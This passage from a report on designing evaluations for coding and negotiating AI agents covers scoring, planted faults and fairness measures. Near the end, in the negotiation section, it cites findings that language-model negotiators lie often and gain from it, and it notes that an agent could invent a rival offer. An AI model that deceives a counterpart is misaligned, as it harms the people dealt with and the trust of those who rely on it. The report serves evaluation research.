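| Network | No internet access† | The agent couldn't copy a published fix, but nobody learns how well it looks things up |
| Budget | 2 hours and $5 per run† | Applies to work within those limits |
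| Stopping and retries | A run ends when the agent submits or reaches a limit. No submission counts as unresolved. The harness repeats a run only if the machine fails† | Failing to finish counts against the agent |
| Reset | A new container for every run, with files that the harness checks against the original† | Analysts can count the runs separately |
| Runs | Three ordinary runs and one with a planted fault, per task and agent† | Supports average rates, with little evidence on reliability |
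| Scorer | A program applies the patch in a clean container, then runs the issue's tests and the project's other tests† | "Resolved" means that the issue's tests pass |

Resolution is the share of ordinary runs in which the patch passes every test for the issue.† Collateral damage is the share of ordinary runs in which the patch breaks at least one test that used to pass.† The damage measure also covers failed runs, because a run that meets SWE-bench's combined pass mark cannot have broken any of those tests.

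Patch locality, which means limiting a repair to the code that needs it, is harder to define. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful runs by 18 models. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer who fixed the issue, but most of the extra edits were tests and documentation. For code alone, the ratio was 0.86. To identify unnecessary edits, they therefore removed each changed block of code in turn and reran the tests. If a test failed, they counted the block as necessary.

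The specification uses the share of needed blocks, measured only on tasks that both agents resolved.† Without this restriction, an agent could look worse just because it resolved more of the large tasks. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer jobs, the share was lower for agents and developers alike.

To measure recovery, the harness plants one fault. The editing tool reports success but doesn't save the agent's first change to a source file.† The agent recovers if it reads the unchanged file and makes the change again before it submits.† *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) planted a similar fault in τ-bench's airline tasks, where a booking change appeared to succeed but had no effect. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 57 of these they never saw the real booking, and in 27 they saw it too late. In the other 17 they saw it before they relied on the report, so only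 those runs show agents disregarding evidence they already had.

Builders therefore need to record when the agent first sees contrary evidence, and to define what counts as such evidence. A failing test isn't enough, because the tool might have saved a change that didn't work. Builders also need to keep the wording of the tools fixed. When He and colleagues removed a cue to read the booking back, agents relied on the false report in all 115 runs, up from 76.

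Planting the fault at a fixed point also avoids a weakness of random faults. In the pseudocode that Rabanser and colleagues publish, one call in five gets a fault, but the harness retries the call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and 70 per cent chance of success in turn. Only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5 per cent of the faults remain after the retries, or about 2 per cent of all calls. This may partly explain why most of the models they tested looked so robust.

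The company switches to B if the 95 per cent interval for B's lead in tasks resolved is entirely above zero and the interval for the extra damage B does is entirely below 5 points.† It publishes locality and recovery but doesn't use them to decide, because their definitions are less settled.† With 200 tasks, the company has roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real 10-point lead, if the agents resolve about 60 and 70 per cent of tasks and their results correlate at 0.5.

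A win for B wouldn't show that its model is better than A's, that B would do as well in another programming language, or that B recovers from other kinds of fault. It also wouldn't show that the patches are good enough to use. Goel and colleagues cite a study in which maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that pass SWE-bench.

### Changing the test access

García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, ran an experiment that shows what happens when test access changes. Their agents write programs to control simulated devices such as pumps and heaters. Seven models attempted five tasks three times under each of four rules, with the same hidden tests throughout. The table gives passes out of 15 for three of the models:

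| What the agent may do | gpt-5.4 | qwen3.5-27B | qwen3.5-35B-A3B | What a pass supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submit once, without testing aids | 13 | 8 | 4 | It can write correct code from a description |
| Submit once, after testing its own work | 14 | 9 | 4 | It can also judge when its code is ready |
| Submit repeatedly and see pass or fail | 15 | 9 | 8 | It can find a solution if it learns whether each attempt passed |
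| Submit repeatedly and see detailed failures | 14 | 12 | 10 | It can repair a mistake that somebody has pointed out |

The 35B model gained most from feedback, which suggests that it is better at repairing code than checking it. The evidence is weak because 15 runs per cell give 80 per cent power only for differences of roughly 45 to 50 points, and this model's largest gain is 40. The last two rules also allow more submissions, so some of the gain may come from extra attempts.

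Suppose the company lets A and B each submit ten times and see whether the issue's tests passed.† It can no longer claim that each agent had to check its own work. The claim becomes "Agent B resolves more faults than agent A when tests for the fault already exist." This is useful to a company whose engineers write a failing test before they hand over a fault. It is little evidence of how the agents would handle a fault that a customer has just reported, because nobody has written the test yet.

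The scorer also has to change, because once agents search for a patch that passes the issue's tests, those tests are no longer an independent check. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) warns that test feedback during repair blurs the boundary between finding a patch and checking it. The builders would need a second set of tests for the final score. The winner might also change if A is better at checking its own work and B is better at using feedback.

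### An agent that negotiates

Suppose an airline wants an agent to book hotel rooms for stranded passengers, and the hotels use agents of their own.† The claim is: "With hotels that follow four published policies, the agent reaches a deal when one is possible, doesn't take advantage of hotels in a hurry, and clears up misunderstandings before it commits."†

| Field | Setting | Effect on the claim |
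|---|---|---|
| Roles | The evaluated agent buys for the airline, and a program plays the hotel† | No evidence about selling |
| Terms | Price per room and latest cancellation time† | Only the price affects the payoffs, so there is no evidence about finding trades that help both sides |
| Private information | Only the agent knows the airline's highest price. Only the hotel knows its lowest price and how urgently it wants a deal† | The agent has to bargain without knowing how far the hotel will go |
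| Hidden constraints | The hotel can't accept cancellations after 4 pm and discloses this only if asked. In a quarter of cases, its lowest price is above the airline's highest† | Covers finding out limits and walking away |
| Counterpart policies | The hotel is patient or hurried, and either matches the airline's concessions or concedes at a fixed pace, with equal numbers of all four combinations† | Applies to this mix of hotels |
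| Hotel's wording | A dated language model puts each offer into words but can't change it† | The score also depends on that model's style |
| Turn order | The sides alternate, and the airline opens half of the negotiations† | Averages out any advantage from opening |
| Stopping rule | Acceptance, walking away, or eight rounds without a deal† | Slow bargaining can count as failure |
| Memory and reset | Neither side remembers earlier negotiations† | No evidence about lasting business relationships |
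| Cases | 400, the same for every agent. Of the 300 in which a deal is possible, 100 include a planted misunderstanding† | Agents face the same starting conditions |
| Admitted evidence | Both private briefs, all messages, offers and corrections, the outcome, and the hotel program's internal state† | The evaluator can check what the hotel "understood" |

The scripted hotel follows the design of *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which the evaluator knows the counterpart's private values and policy but the agent doesn't. Keeping binding offers separate from messages makes payoffs much easier to calculate, according to work cited in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026).

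The first measure is the share of possible deals that the agent reaches, with deals beyond the airline's limit counted separately. A high agreement rate is easy to get. In *TERMS-Bench*, a simple rule that gave up 30 per cent of its remaining room at every offer reached 99.9 per cent of possible deals but captured 38.7 per cent of the available surplus. Among models that agreed at least 97 per cent of the time, the share of surplus captured ranged from 52.2 to 69.4 per cent. Agreement is therefore more useful as a minimum requirement than as a way to rank good agents.

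Fairness starts from how the two sides divide the surplus:

airline's share = (airline's highest price − agreed price) / (airline's highest price − hotel's lowest price)

If the limits are $120 and $80 and they agree on $90, the airline gets 30/40, or 75 per cent.† The fairness measure is the airline's average share with hurried hotels minus its share with patient ones.† Hurried hotels concede faster, so even an agent that treated every hotel identically would show a gap. The builders therefore run a fixed-concession rule on the same cases and subtract its gap.†

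In the cases with a planted misunderstanding, the hotel's first reply misstates the cancellation time, and the hotel program keeps the wrong time until the agent uses a "correct a term" action.† Repair is the share of these cases in which the agent corrects the time before either side accepts.† The action makes repairs easy to count, but seeing it in the menu may remind agents to look for mistakes.

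The airline starts a trial with real hotels if the agent reaches at least 95 per cent of possible deals, never exceeds its price limit, has an adjusted fairness gap of at most 10 points, and repairs at least 90 of the 100 misunderstandings.† A person approves every contract in the trial.† Even with no price violations in 400 negotiations, the true violation rate could be as high as about 0.7 per cent.

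The agent could meet every threshold while inventing a cheaper offer from the hotel next door, so the result wouldn't show that it is honest. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) used model judges to identify lies in negotiations between language models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23.3 per cent when there were several issues to trade and 50.4 per cent when there was only a price, a setting close to the hotel case. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a larger share.

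### Why the scorer and counterparts are harder to fix

Tests for a code repair can be wrong, but anyone can run the program and see what it does. Zhang and colleagues point out that negotiation has no such built-in check. The builders create one when they invent the lowest price the hotel will accept. If they set it at $60 instead of $80, the airline's share of the same $90 deal falls from 75 to 50 per cent.

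Both the counterpart's offers and its messages affect how much surplus a model captures. *TERMS-Bench* compares counterparts whose messages give useful hints about their attitude with ones whose messages are muted. All 13 models captured less surplus when the hints were present, by 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points. Builders therefore have to keep the version and prompt of the model that writes the messages fixed, even though it makes no decisions and has no control over prices.

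Outcomes also give little evidence of why an agent did well or badly. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) finds that agents often infer the other side's preferences accurately and early but don't reliably use that knowledge to bargain.

A saved copy of a repository is a good substitute for the original because a repository doesn't react to an agent's manner. Hotel staff might become stubborn if an agent is pushy, and a script captures only the reactions its builders thought of. Agents could also learn the four published policies. Zhang and colleagues replaced their artificial prices with ones based on Amazon's price history and got a similar ranking of 11 models (a rank correlation of 0.90). This suggests that the ranking doesn't depend much on the artificial prices, but they kept the counterpart's policy the same, so the test doesn't show whether the ranking depends on that policy.

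### Changing the counterpart

Suppose the builders replace the scripted hotels with agents that run on a language model.† The negotiations will probably seem more natural, but the agreement rate now describes a pair of agents. Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, had models divide shared resources between private projects. The table gives the joint reward as a percentage of the best possible when the models' goals conflicted most, with 40 games for each pairing:

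| Evaluated model | With GPT-5 Mini | With Claude Sonnet 4.5 | With Qwen 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini | 68.2 | 79.8 | 74.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.8 | 63.7 | 63.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 74.0 | 63.8 | 56.8 |

GPT-5 Mini ranks first when the counterpart is Sonnet or Qwen, and last when the counterpart is another copy of GPT-5 Mini. A benchmark in which a single language model plays the hotel could therefore support only a claim about dealing with that model in that role.

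The change also undermines the other two measures. The airline's share now depends on how well the hotel's model bargains, and the evaluator no longer knows what the hotel has understood, so must infer any misunderstanding from the conversation. Yao, Zou and Hawkins used a model judge for this and compared its labels with human labels on 40 rounds. Agreement was lowest on whether the players had recovered from a misunderstanding, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

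Builders could instead have every model negotiate with every other in both roles, as *PieArena* does with 13 models. *PieArena* then rates each model's skill using a statistical method that adjusts for role and for who speaks first. These ratings support claims about relative skill within the group, but they don't measure how often the airline's agent would get a room. A single rating per model also can't show that two particular models work unusually well or badly together.

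### Where two competent teams could still differ

Two teams could agree on every heading in these specifications and still fill them in differently. For patch locality, *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) compares the number of files, lines and functions changed with the reference patch, rather than measuring which changes were necessary. Teams that measure necessity must also choose a test for it. When Goel and colleagues used only the task's tests, agents' code scored 2.3 points higher on necessity than developers' code. They also tried a broader check, which counts a block as necessary if removing it changes behaviour in the same way as the developer's patch, and agents scored 4.5 points lower than developers. The broader check probably favours developers because it uses the developer's patch as its reference.

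The specification's measure of collateral damage treats a patch that breaks one test the same as one that breaks hundreds. *TDAD* (2026) instead uses the share of all previously passing tests that fail, because one of its patches broke 322. The paper also excludes empty patches, which made up 14 per cent of one agent configuration's results and 26 per cent of another's, so the two configurations' rates cover different sets of tasks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses the net change in failing tests, which is zero for a patch that repairs three tests and breaks three others.

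Whether an agent appears to have recovered depends on when a team scores it. In the *SSCBench* runs where agents saw the real booking only after relying on the false report, 26 of 27 had dropped the false belief by the end. In the runs where they saw the booking first, 14 of 17 still held the false belief at the end. A team that scores the agent's final position would count the first group as a success, while a team that scores the first error would count both groups as failures. Neither team would know whether the agent had corrected what it did in the meantime.

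Teams could also choose different faults. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) lists some that a retry can fix, such as a brief timeout, and others that it can't, such as a suspended account. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reasonably asks evaluators to state which faults they planted and under what conditions.

Fairness leaves the most room for disagreement. Suppose agent C takes 50 per cent of the surplus from patient hotels and 90 per cent from hurried ones, while agent D takes 70 per cent from both.† With equal numbers of each kind of hotel, both agents average 20 points from an even split, so a team that defines fairness as an even split would rate them equally. A team that compares each agent's share from the two kinds of hotel would find a gap of 40 points for C and none for D. Another team might reject both measures, because the airline is paying the agent to get a low price.

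Papers also differ in how they define repair. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) labels individual messages as attempts at repair, while *Communicating about Space* (2026) gives the whole conversation one score for whether the agents recovered from a wrong line of reasoning. Two agents that correct several small misunderstandings but miss the important one would do well on the first measure and badly on the second. Teams may also disagree about how much to penalise delay. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports the value of deals both before and after discounting for the time they took.

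The teams can test many of these differences by scoring the same stored runs under both sets of rules and checking whether the decision changes. That won't work for the choice of faults, the mix of hotels or the number of rounds, because those choices affect what the agent does. To test these, each team would have to rerun the agents under the other's conditions.
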